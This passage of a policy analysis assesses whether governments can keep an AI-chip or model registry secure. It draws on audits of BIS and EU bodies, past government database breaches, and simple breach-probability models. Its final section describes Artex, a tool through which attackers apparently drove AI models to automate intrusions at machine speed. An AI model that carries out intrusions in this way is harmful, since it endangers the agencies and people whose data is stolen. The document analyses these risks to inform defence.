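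Much of the 2015 audit concerns neglected routine work. BIS scanned its most sensitive systems for flaws every month, but the scanning tool was 15 months out of date and staff had not reviewed the results for over a year. Two of the scans thoroughly checked only about half of the components. At one site the auditors selected a server to examine and found that nobody there knew its password. BIS security staff said other priorities had overwhelmed them. They updated the scanner after an urgent memo from the auditors, and BIS agreed to all five recommendations.

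The two reviews examined different things, so they can't show whether BIS's security improved over the decade. Both show a similar gap between security documents and the systems they covered. In 2015, BIS had a written monitoring strategy that complied with every applicable policy, but it had no list of what it was monitoring. The plan for Network A also described protection that did not exist.

Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS plans to overhaul its information technology, including its investigations system, one of the two systems in the 2015 audit. The investigations system already tracks checks on foreign buyers, so it or its successor would be a natural place to store the Chip Security Act's diversion reports. A replacement could include the access limits that the licensing application lacks.

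But Commerce is often late with new systems. Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) found that the cost of a new finance system had risen from $341 million to at least $410 million. One bureau's moves to that system and to a new grants system were each three years behind schedule. A regime that depends on the BIS overhaul should therefore start only after the new system has passed a test, rather than on a date set now.

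### Staff and money

BIS has taken on a lot of work since 2022, as the government has expanded controls on China and Russia. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended in its June 2025 report *Export Controls* that BIS make a long-term plan for the people and resources its growing workload requires. Commerce agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

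The 2026 enforcement audit indicates how stretched the bureau is. Over five fiscal years, BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 14,600. Of those checks, 99 were still open in the investigations system. Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99, and 38 of the rest had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of this from the auditors, partly because the system can't send reminders and supervisors have to look up each case by hand.

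Those are failures of enforcement, not of computer security, but they matter for the registry's integrity. Catching a false entry requires regularly comparing the registry with other records, and BIS was not managing that kind of routine follow-up for 642 cases. It would be optimistic to expect it for two million chips without new staff or a good deal of automation.

The shortages extend to the wider Commerce Department, whose central technology office was 35 percent short of staff in late 2025, according to officials there. Executive orders that year required staff cuts and closer scrutiny of contracts. In August 2025, GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) counted 23 unfinished recommendations for the department's technology chief. GAO had previously asked the department, for example, to finish setting up its logging of security events, which investigators need to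 reconstruct what an intruder did.

More money would solve only some of these problems. Randomly generated initial passwords and a helpdesk that checks callers' identities cost very little, and BIS had neither. A team that searches for hidden intruders is expensive, as is new licensing software. Congress could reasonably attach security funding to a chip registry, but the funding would be weak evidence of better security until someone repeated the simulated attack.

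### The European Commission's two breaches

In the European Union, a model registry would probably belong to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Intruders breached Commission systems twice in the first three months of 2026.

The first attack reached the central system that manages staff mobile devices. The European Commission said it found traces of the attack on January 30, contained it and cleaned the system within nine hours, and detected no compromised phones. Nine hours is a good time for a clean-up, but it doesn't include how long the intruders had access before they were detected. They may have obtained some employees' names and mobile numbers. Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026) adds that the Commission promised to review its security.

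CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, published a detailed account of the second, larger breach. In March, the Commission received a tampered version of Trivy, a security-scanning program it used, through the normal update channel. On March 19, attackers used the tampered version to obtain a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The Commission's security centre received alerts on March 24, and the Commission disabled the key the next day. By then the attackers had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which an extortion group published on March 28. The data came from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web-hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies.

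On March 27, while the investigation was still under way, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission's internal systems were not affected, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). CERT-EU's findings are consistent with this. The stolen key could have let the attackers move into other Commission accounts, but investigators found no sign that they had. The attackers also did not alter any websites or take them offline.

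The spokesman's description of the stolen data was less accurate. Agence Europe's *New cyber attack targeting europa.eu platform* (2026) quotes him as saying on March 30 that the data were "already in the public domain". But CERT-EU found names, usernames, email addresses and about 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of those files were automatic notices with little content, but some may include messages from members of the public. A company whose filings were in a breached system should treat the agency's first account of the damage as provisional.

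The March breach can be read as encouraging for a future registry, because the Commission kept its public websites apart from its internal systems and the thieves got only the less sensitive side. The Commission also noticed the attack without an auditor's help. However, it took five days, and one of the warning signs was an unusually large flow of data. The stolen files came to 340 gigabytes uncompressed. A one-gigabyte registry is less than a third of one percent of that, and might have been stolen without causing an alert. The attackers also got in through a tool the Commission ran to improve its security, which suggests that diligence may not be enough.

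The European Court of Auditors surveyed 65 EU bodies for *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) and concluded that their preparedness did not match the threats. Only 58 percent had a security strategy or plan approved by senior management, and 60 percent had no independent chief of information security.

The Commission was the only one of seven bodies examined closely that had structured procedures for checking whether its departments followed security policy. But each Commission department is responsible for its own systems, and only five were using the tool that tracked compliance with the policy's 580 controls, so the technology department had no overview of the whole institution. Judging the AI Office's security requires knowing how the particular systems that hold its files perform, which neither the average for 65 bodies nor a single score for the Commission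 would show.

One of the auditors' recommendations, binding security rules, became law in a regulation of December 2023. The regulation requires EU bodies to report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. In March 2026 the Commission notified CERT-EU the day after its first alerts. Prompt reporting improves how the EU handles a breach, but it does not recover stolen data.

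### Britain's independent checks

British experience suggests that agencies' ratings of their own security are unreliable. Until 2023, departments assessed themselves against minimum security standards, and officials used their answers to estimate that a quarter of government organisations met the standards in 2022. The government then introduced GovAssure, in which independent reviewers check the departments' answers.

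The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) gives the results of GovAssure's first year. Thirty-five departments put forward 72 systems critical to their most important services, and reviewers examined 58 of them. They found significant gaps across departments in basic controls, such as knowing what equipment they have and monitoring it for attacks. Officials told ministers that the risk was "extremely high". Because GovAssure uses a different standard from the old self-assessments, comparing the results doesn't reveal how much departments had overrated themselves. But the government did learn about specific weaknesses that the self-assessments had not revealed.

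The scheme left out old systems, and many of its controls would not have suited them. Departments reported at least 228 of these systems in March 2024, rated 63 as high risk, and had no fully funded repair plan for 120. Staffing was as bad as in Washington. A third of cybersecurity posts in central government were vacant or filled by temporary workers in 2023–24, and in several departments more than half were vacant. Officials blamed pay and slow recruitment. Some departments had also cut back their security programmes to pay for other things.

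The National Audit Office looked only at systems at the "official" level, the lowest British classification, and the EU's auditors also excluded classified systems, so this evidence covers only ordinary government computing. A government could put a chip registry on a secret network, which might be much safer, but these reviews provide no evidence either way. A secret network would also make the registry harder to use for inspectors and foreign partners without clearance. Classification doesn't prevent staff errors either, since three BIS employees saved their classified login details on an unclassified network.

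### How to weigh an audit

A simulated attack is the best of these sources because it measures performance. It shows whether the auditors could get the records out, regardless of the agency's policies. But it covers only a few networks during one period, under assumptions the auditors chose.

Compliance scores are broader but mostly measure paperwork and procedure. Commerce OIG rates the whole department each year on a scale from 1 to 5, where the top two levels indicate mature security. For fiscal year 2024, the department scored 2 for identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks and responding to them, and 3 for recovery. The scores were the same as in 2023, and two were lower than in 2022. They are useful for judging whether the department is improving. But the detection score summarises hundreds of systems, so nobody could have worked out from a 2 that one BIS network would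 detect nothing, and even a 4 would not have ruled that out.

Audits also go out of date quickly, some findings faster than others. The auditors finished their evaluation of BIS in April 2025, 20 months before December 2026. BIS could have removed its default passwords in a week, so that finding may well be obsolete. The licensing application cannot separate users because of its design, and a shortage of security staff usually lasts for years, so both problems probably remain unless BIS can show otherwise. The EU auditors' evidence stops in October 2021, before the new regulation, and is now mainly useful as history. An assessor can give less weight to old findings that the agency could have fixed quickly, and check the others again.

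All of these reviews share a bias, because auditors look for faults and report the ones they find. A poor result for a government agency does not show that a chip company or a cloud provider would do better. Anyone who proposes leaving the data with companies should first test those companies with the same simulated attack.

Good evidence may also become harder to get. In January 2026, the inspector general finished a similar evaluation of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce bureau that promotes American exports and enforces trade remedies. Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of the International Trade Administration's Cyber Incident Detection and Response* (2026) is only a short public notice, because the department asserted that the full report was controlled information and should stay private. The semiannual report shows that the full report contained two recommendations, compared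 with 13 for BIS, which may be a good sign but is very limited evidence. The secrecy is reasonable, since the report may describe weaknesses that are still unrepaired. But an agency can publish how many days its staff took to notice the auditors' intrusion, and whether the auditors extracted any records, without revealing how they did it.

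## Learning from breaches of comparable government databases

Auditors can measure how far an intruder could get inside an agency, but a real breach shows what thieves took and what stopped them from taking more. The most useful breaches for judging a compute regime are those of databases like the one it would keep. Such databases store, in one place, information that companies or agencies had to hand over and that would help a hostile state. Maine's 2023 breach, one of Villasenor's examples, is a poor match because it exposed ordinary people's personal details. Six other breaches between 2014 and 2026 come closer, and in the closest match the intruders seem to have taken nothing.

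### The chemical-security database

Until July 2023, American sites that held large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to tell the government what they had and how they guarded it. They filed this information through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and also helps other federal agencies defend their networks. In January 2024, intruders got into a device in front of the filing system.

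CISA (2024) listed what the companies had filed in a letter to them. An initial survey described a site's layout, its chemicals and how it stored them, much as a chip registry would describe the contents of a data centre. Sites that the programme covered then filed an assessment of their weaknesses, such as poor training, and a plan of their existing and intended defences. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities during January incident* adds that these documents covered alarms, barriers and computer security. President Biden's 2023 order asked AI developers for the same kind of information about how they protected model weights, so this breach is the nearest thing to a real test of Villasenor's fear that a thief would steal a "roadmap".

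The device was an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, which lets remote users connect to a private network. The intrusion began on January 23. The intruders installed a webshell, a small program that let them run commands on the device over the web, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on January 26, took the system offline immediately and isolated it from the rest of the network.

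CISA's investigators found no sign that the intruders had got past the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted all the records with AES-256, a standard cipher with 2^256 possible keys, so any copied files would have been unreadable without the keys, which the intruders could not get through the device. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 10^51 years to try them all, so a thief has to steal the key or log in as someone entitled to use it.

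This is good evidence that a government can protect such files. CISA's finding that nothing left the system depends on its own investigation and on whatever traces the intruders failed to erase, but the encryption would have protected the files even if the investigators had missed a theft. CISA has not said who the intruders were, and they may have been trying the same flaw on every Ivanti device they could find rather than looking for these files. Intruders like that will probably move on when they find encrypted records, whereas a spy who came for the records would start looking for an employee's password. The case is also weaker evidence about BIS, which does not specialise in computer security as CISA does.

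The filings that the intruders came near covered 16 years, from June 2007 to July 2023, when Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse. Six months later, CISA still kept them on a system that outside users could reach. It had some reason to keep them, since Congress might have revived the programme, and sites would then have had to file everything again if the records had been deleted. But an archive with no outside connection would have served that purpose just as well. Deleting filings after five years would also have helped. If sites had filed at an even rate, this would have removed about 70 percent of the records before the intruders arrived.

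An AI regulator should lose even less from a limit of that kind, because developers' filings go out of date sooner. A chemical plant's fences and tanks may stay in place for decades, while a developer may rebuild its computer systems every year or two. The regulator has little use for a two-year-old description of how a developer guarded its weights, but a thief might still find a weakness in it that nobody had fixed.

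CISA sent its letter on June 20, 2024, nearly five months after the discovery. If the intruders had read the files, the companies would have spent those months relying on defences that the intruders knew about. The system also held the names and birth dates of workers whom the government had checked for terrorist links. CISA had never collected the workers' addresses, so it had to ask their employers to pass on the warning. Collecting less data usually reduces the harm of a breach, but here it also made the victims harder to reach. A chip registry could also struggle to reach end-users, who may never have dealt with the agency that holds their names.

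### Intruders with a working login

Encryption protected the chemical files because the intruders could not log in as users. The system decrypts a record when an employee opens it, and it will do the same for anyone using that employee's stolen login.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the files from background investigations of people seeking security clearances. Applicants had to list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use, all of which a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail or recruitment. Intruders entered OPM's network in May 2014 with a contractor's login and copied the investigation files that summer. OPM discovered them in April 2015. By its count, they took background records on 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, and personnel files on 4.2 million.

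Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, told a House committee in June 2015 that encrypting OPM's files, which critics blamed the agency for not doing, would not have helped because the intruders had valid logins. Limiting what each login could open might have helped more. If each account in the hypothetical registry of two million chips could view at most 500 entries a day, an intruder with one account would need eleven years to read it all and would get about 8 percent of it in eleven months. Old records also made the loss at OPM larger, as they could have at CISA. OPM warned that anyone it had investigated since 2000 was probably affected.

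Intruders also used an employee's account to break into the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which decides whether medicines are safe enough to sell in the EU. A company has to send EMA its confidential research before it can sell a new drug, just as an AI developer might have to file details of an unreleased model. EMA disclosed the breach on December 9, 2020, while it was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had accessed documents from their vaccine application on an EMA server, according to Security Affairs' *EMA: Some of Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine data was leaked online*.

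*EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reports that EMA discovered the intrusion because a staff member's account was logging in at unusual times. Gizmodo, citing the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, reports that Russian intruders had been inside for more than a month after exploiting flaws in EMA's two-step login, and that Chinese spies had got in earlier that year through a German university. Both claims come from unnamed sources. EMA named no culprit and said that the intruders had reached only one application.

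In January 2021 somebody posted some of the stolen documents online. The individual emails were authentic, but the thieves had combined messages from different people and added their own titles "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines", as EMA put it. Similarly, a thief who could copy a chip registry but not change it could publish a doctored version that listed an honest company's chips as missing, and the regulator could not easily refute it without releasing the real, confidential entries. However, the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* concluded that the EMA leak had not so far damaged Dutch people's trust in vaccines.

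### Access through other organisations

OPM's contractor is one example of how an agency's outside partners can give intruders a way in. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on an unclassified system. The system held the results of surveillance orders, according to a notice to Congress that AP obtained. These included records of which numbers a phone had exchanged calls with, which don't include what anyone said. According to the same notice, quoted in Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026), the intruders used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure to get around the FBI's security controls.

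Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) cites two people familiar with the breach, who said it exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. The FBI has not said how long the intruders were inside the system or how much they saw, and Nextgov/FCW could not confirm reports of a link to China.

A phone number is not much of a secret, but a spy who finds one in that system learns that the FBI is watching the person who uses it. A former Dutch police investigator told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign intelligence service could use such data to decide which contacts to drop and which agents to bring home. Smugglers could get the same kind of warning from the diversion reports that BIS would collect under the Chip Security Act, even if a thief got only the names.

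Some designs leave sensitive data with companies instead of storing it on government computers, but companies can be breached too. In a breach in 2024, a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon got into telephone companies around the world, including the systems that handle wiretap requests from the police. This exposed information about whom the police were monitoring, two years before the FBI's breach. Keeping location data with chip makers or cloud providers would remove one target from BIS, but it could give a foreign state several new ones.

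Sharing the data with other government agencies also creates more targets. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, collects reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions and reports on large cash payments. FinCEN closely resembles the office that would run a chip registry, since companies file with it by law and many other agencies want the data. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that in 2019 about 14,000 people at some 450 outside agencies could search the database directly. Another 11 agencies had received complete copies, which they loaded into their own systems and opened to about 35,000 users.

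FinCEN encrypted the copies before sending them, but their security then depended on the agencies that received them. FinCEN had no record of why it began giving out full copies in 2005 and no written reviews of agencies' requests, and it did not check later whether the agencies still needed the data. One agency had not signed an agreement covering its copy. FinCEN accepted all 14 recommendations and said it would reassess each agency's access every five years, though the auditors had not verified the changes.

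Earlier reports in the same audit series covered FinCEN's data retention (2023) and how it grants and revokes access (2024). The February 2026 report relied mostly on conditions in 2019, so today's numbers could be quite different. It describes how sharing can grow over the years without anyone deciding that it should. Customs officers, criminal investigators and intelligence agencies would all have good reasons to request access to a chip registry, and each request might be sensible on its own.

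FinCEN restricts access much more tightly to its second database, which lists the people who own companies. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that FinCEN had let in only six law enforcement agencies, three of which later left the pilot. FinCEN also reviews each user's activity every month and automatically removes inactive accounts. A government can evidently limit access when it builds the limits in from the start. However, few people were using the database by then. Searches fell sharply in late 2024, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99 percent of the entities from reporting, so the tighter rules have not yet been tested under heavy demand.

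### FinCEN's outage in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, nine months after the audit, FinCEN disclosed that intruders had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems". It took some systems offline as a precaution. Batches of reports filed automatically had stopped going through on November 18, according to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026), and FinCEN posted a notice about the disruption two days later. It has not said whether the intruders caused the disruption.

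The losses are also unknown. Greig (2026) reports in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that, according to a FinCEN spokesperson, investigators had no evidence of a breach of either the bank-report or the ownership database. That early statement is reassuring, but the European Commission's first account of its own March breach proved too optimistic. Otto (2026) notes in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* that FinCEN had not disclosed how the intruders got in, how long they stayed, or whether they took or altered anything. No public information connects the breach to the faults described in the audit.

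The outage itself is easier to learn from. FinCEN's order gave affected filers until December 30 to submit reports due between November 18 and December 29, so a bank report due on the first day could arrive six weeks late without penalty. Markovic (2026), in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty in string of federal breaches*, infers from the order that the disruption also affected filings about company ownership. FinCEN normally receives about 88,000 records a day, so even a partial stoppage soon delays a lot of information.

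FinCEN reduced the damage by keeping a telephone hotline open for urgent reports of suspicious activity, and banks still had to monitor transactions during the outage. A chip regime would need a similar fallback, because six weeks without reports would give smugglers time to ship chips abroad before anyone asked where they were. The regulator could accept routine filings late, as long as companies kept up their own checks and could still report a missing shipment by phone.

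### The website where companies submit their secrets

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has a website called the Acquisition Research Center where companies offer their technology to intelligence agencies. Submission is voluntary, but a company that wants a contract with those agencies has to submit its ideas. In 2025, hackers got into the site's unclassified section. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they took companies' proprietary information and personal details. According to people familiar with the breach, the stolen information included data from a CIA technology programme called Digital Hammer. How the hackers got in and how long they went undetected are not public.

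The site also has a classified section, and the office told the affected companies that the breach did not appear to involve classified information. Separating the two sections therefore seems to have limited the loss. But critics said that the agencies should not have used the unclassified section for such contracts. A collection of unclassified proposals could show a foreign state what kinds of technology the CIA wanted.

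A regulator that moved its chip registry or model files to a secret network would still face this problem. Most companies that have to file will not have access to that network, so they will need to send their filings to an ordinary website or email address, where the filings will build up unless somebody removes them. A receiving site that passes filings to a more secure system and deletes its own copies after a day holds about a thousandth as much as one that keeps them for three years. Intruders who stayed on the site could still read new filings as they came in, but not the ones already deleted.

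### Comparing the losses

| Breach | What the system held | Way in | Time to detection | Known loss | What limited the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical-security database, 2024 | Sites' chemicals, weaknesses and defences | Remote-access device | Three days | None found | Encryption, with the keys out of reach; intruders got no further than the device |
| FinCEN, 2026 | Banks' reports and company ownership | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; no evidence so far of a breach of the two main databases | Unclear |
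| FBI surveillance network, 2026 | Results of surveillance orders | Internet provider's infrastructure | Not disclosed | Targets' phone numbers; full extent not disclosed | Unclear, though call records omit what people said |
| Spy-satellite agency's website, 2025 | Companies' proposals | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Proprietary and personal information | Separate classified section |
| US personnel office, 2014–15 | Background investigations and personnel files | Contractor's login | About eleven months | Background records on 21.5 million people and 4.2 million personnel files | Very little |
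| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Drug companies' applications | Staff account; reportedly flaws in the two-step login | Reportedly more than a month | Vaccine documents and internal emails | Intruders reached only one application |

The table can't show how often governments lose this kind of data. It leaves out breaches that nobody noticed. The BIS auditors' intrusion into Network A would have been one of these if they had been spies. It also leaves out databases that kept intruders out for decades, because they don't make the news. Suppose intruders breach 20 of 100 comparable databases in ten years, and the agencies notice 12 of those breaches and disclose eight. A newspaper reader sees eight failures and no successes, and may conclude that every such database leaks. Dividing the eight by 100 gives a breach rate of 8 percent, less than half the true rate of 20 percent.

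Even known breaches are hard to count. Intruders reportedly reached the FBI's national crime database in November 2026. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) described this as potentially the bureau's second incident of the year, after a September breach of its job site. It would be the third if the February intrusion into the surveillance network is included.

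Missing cases could also distort the lessons about design. Agencies that monitor their systems well discover more intrusions, so their cases appear more often and make intruders look easier to catch. The most skilled spies may have defeated encryption somewhere without anyone finding out. Only the chemical-security case ended with no known loss, and it combined encryption, a barrier behind the device and quick detection, so it is unclear which of them mattered most.

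It is still possible to work out what each protection does against a particular intruder. The size of a loss depends on how many records the agency has and how many of them one intrusion can open:

records exposed = filings per year × years kept × share that one stolen login can open

If an agency receives 1,000 filings a year, keeps them for 16 years, and lets any login open all of them, one stolen password exposes 16,000 filings. If it keeps them for two years and limits each login to 5 percent of them, the same theft exposes 100. The intruder is just as likely to get in, but the loss is 160 times smaller. If an intruder reaches the stored files without a login, encryption can keep all of them unreadable, as long as the keys are stored elsewhere.

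Short retention is the least burdensome of these measures and the most dependable, because intruders can't steal a record once every copy has been deleted. But it doesn't suit every record in a compute regime. Inspectors may need a chip's full ownership history to trace a diversion that happened years ago, whereas a regulator can delete most descriptions of a developer's security after the review. Limits on logins are more burdensome because they hinder investigators who have good reason to search widely, as BIS managers argued about their own licensing system.

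Access by outside organisations needs separate attention. In four cases, it is at least partly public how the intruders got in, and three of those involved another organisation's product, login or network. An agency that encrypts its registry and deletes old files can still lose the remaining data if a contractor has a login with full access, or if another agency keeps a full copy on a weaker system. Encryption alone would have done little to stop the auditors at BIS, who had working passwords. An agency could require partners to search the registry instead of taking copies, and close their accounts when they stop using them, as FinCEN does with its ownership database.

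## Estimating the chance of a breach over a regime's lifetime

Past breaches show how intruders get into government databases and what they take, but not how often breaches happen. To estimate a rate, an assessor needs to count both the incidents and the agencies or systems that could have been breached. The United States publishes enough data for a rough estimate.

### From a count of incidents to a yearly rate

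Federal agencies reported 32,211 cyber incidents in fiscal year 2023 and classed 11 of them as major, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). An incident generally counts as major if it is likely to harm national security, the economy or the public, or if it exposes the personal data of at least 100,000 people.

The smaller count is better to use because the total includes minor events such as phishing emails. Dividing the total by the number of agencies gives about 310 incidents per agency per year, which is almost no help in judging whether anyone copied a database.

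The number of agencies comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal computer security. A table in OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) covers 104 civilian agencies, 23 of them large. The yearly rate depends heavily on what the assessor assumes:

| Assumption | Calculation | Major incidents per year |
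| --- | --- | --- |
| All civilian agencies are equally exposed | 11 ÷ 104 | 0.106 per agency |
| Only the large agencies have major incidents | 11 ÷ 23 | 0.48 per agency |
| Each of the 104 agencies runs ten sensitive systems | 11 ÷ 1,040 | 0.011 per system |
| Ten systems each, and agencies notice only 60 percent of incidents | 18.3 ÷ 1,040 | 0.018 per system |

The ten systems and the 60 percent are guesses. The highest rate is 45 times the lowest, mostly because some rates count agencies and others count systems. The Commerce Department, one of the large agencies, includes the weather service and the Census Bureau as well as BIS, so a rate for the whole department would overstate the risk to one BIS database. A rate for the average system probably understates that risk, because a foreign state would not spend months trying to steal what the average system holds.

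Yearly counts also vary by chance. A count of 11 in one year is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 5.5 to 20 a year, so even the 10.6 percent figure in the first row could be as low as 5 percent or as high as 19 percent.

The count also omits national security systems, which OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) exempts from its reporting rules, so the public figures are a poor guide to a registry on a secret network. Security also varies between agencies. GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) reports that inspectors general judged the security programmes of 15 of 23 civilian agencies ineffective, so an average across all 23 would be too pessimistic for the other eight.

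HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review* reports that CISA handled more than 30,000 incidents in 2025, close to the 2023 total, but that figure doesn't separate out major incidents.

For one sensitive but unclassified database, a 2 to 10 percent chance of a breach each year seems a reasonable starting range. This is a judgement informed by the count, and someone who expects foreign states to prioritise a chip registry as a target should start near the top of that range.

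### From a yearly rate to a lifetime risk

If the chance of a breach in one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p. The chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p)^T, so

chance of at least one breach in T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Yearly chance | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
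| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years is a common shortcut. It works well for small risks but not for large ones, since 10 percent a year for ten years would come to 100 percent.

The custodian can also use the formula to set a target. To keep the ten-year risk below 10 percent, the yearly chance of a breach can be at most about 1 percent, which is below the starting range.

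Extra copies raise the risk in the same way as extra years. Suppose ten states in a treaty each hold a full copy of the registry, and each has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that somebody steals at least one copy that year is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. Over ten years there are 100 chances for a breach, one per copy per year, so the risk rises to 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent.

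Better security lowers the overall risk only a little when there are so many chances for a breach. If all ten states halved their yearly risk to 2.5 percent, the chance of at least one breach in ten years would still be 92 percent. If eight states instead gave up their copies and the other two did not improve their security, it would fall to 64 percent.

### When breaches are linked

These calculations assume that breaches are independent, so that a breach of one copy, or in one year, doesn't change the chance of another. Real breaches are often linked, for example because several agencies use the same software.

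If all ten states ran the same program and every breach came from a flaw in it, intruders would get either all of the copies or none. The yearly chance that somebody steals the registry would then be 5 percent instead of 40. That is better for secrecy, since one stolen copy does as much damage as ten. But it is much worse for a regime that relies on the other copies to expose a forged entry or replace a locked file, because the chance that intruders get into all ten in the same year rises from about one in ten trillion with independent copies to one in 20. Real treaty partners would fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme case.

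The risk of a breach is also linked from year to year, because a badly run agency tends to stay badly run. Suppose an assessor can't tell whether a custodian is good, with a 2 percent yearly risk, or poor, with a 10 percent yearly risk, and considers the two equally likely. The ten-year risk is the average of 18 and 65 percent, or about 42 percent. If ten years then pass without a breach, the assessor should raise the probability that the custodian is good from 50 to 70 percent. That update is justified only if the custodian would have noticed a breach, but BIS never noticed the auditors on one of its three networks.

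### The intrusions of November 2026

News of intrusions at the Agriculture Department, the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury came out between November 20 and November 24, 2026. If major incidents occurred independently at the 2023 rate of 11 a year, the chance of four in any given week would be less than one in 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the four may not all qualify as major and because picking the week afterwards can make a coincidence look striking. Still, it suggests that the rate had risen, that the intrusions were linked, or both. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reported that officials initially cited no wider attack.

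The best-established facts concern a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse public and commercial information. Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) quotes a CIA official who acknowledged a disruption to an unclassified network and said that classified systems were not affected. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the exposure was limited.

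Less is certain about the other two systems that officials later connected to it. The FBI has not commented on the reported breach of its National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives, warrants and missing people. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) relies on an AP source, although Greig reports that President Trump said he had been briefed and called the incident "not good". *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites an NBC report that hackers got into an Agriculture Department system that helps to pay farmers. Local police use the FBI's database, and the Agriculture Department's system handles routine payments, so neither is likely to hold classified files.

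The hackers' identity and their use of AI are still only suspected. On December 4, the New York Times reported that US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible for all three intrusions and had used an AI hacking tool called Artex. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. But *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (IANS, 2026) notes that no agency had publicly confirmed who was responsible by that evening, and that the seriousness of the breaches was unclear. A Chinese embassy spokesman objected to the use of cybersecurity to "smear China". In these accounts, the officials did not connect the Treasury intrusion to the others.

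Unclassified data can still be revealing. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that spies could learn American intelligence priorities by seeing what the analysts searched for. A chip registry that logged searches would have the same weakness. A smuggler who read the log would see which companies investigators had looked up, even if the investigators kept their case files elsewhere.

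### How AI changes the odds

Artex shows how AI could make past breach rates underestimate future risk. A Chinese engineer released it in August 2026 as a tool for defenders, and attackers adapted it. It directs other companies' AI models through the steps of an intrusion, usually by trying large numbers of known flaws that the target hasn't repaired. The FBI said in an alert that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). By comparison, CISA and the European Commission each took days to notice their intruders.

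The FBI also said that Artex lets people with little expertise attack many targets at once. If attackers make n attempts a year and each succeeds with probability q, the yearly risk of a breach is 1 − (1 − q)^n. When each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, one attempt a year gives a yearly risk of 5 percent, and five give 23 percent. If the custodian cuts each attempt's chance of success to 1 percent, the yearly risk from five attempts falls back to about 5 percent.

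A custodian has a fair chance of achieving that reduction against Artex, because the tool mostly exploits flaws that already have patches. An agency that installs patches within a day is a much harder target than one that takes a month. BIS has a poor record on this kind of routine work.

AI-assisted attacks can also be easier to spot. Joe Lin, who runs a company that builds hacking tools for the US, told Nextgov/FCW that attackers who use AI tools give up stealth and depth for speed. According to *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Amazon executives said the tools leave recognisable traces, but attackers can still move quickly and blend in. If easily detected attacks replace stealthier ones, agencies will notice a larger share of their breaches, and the official count will rise faster than the true number.

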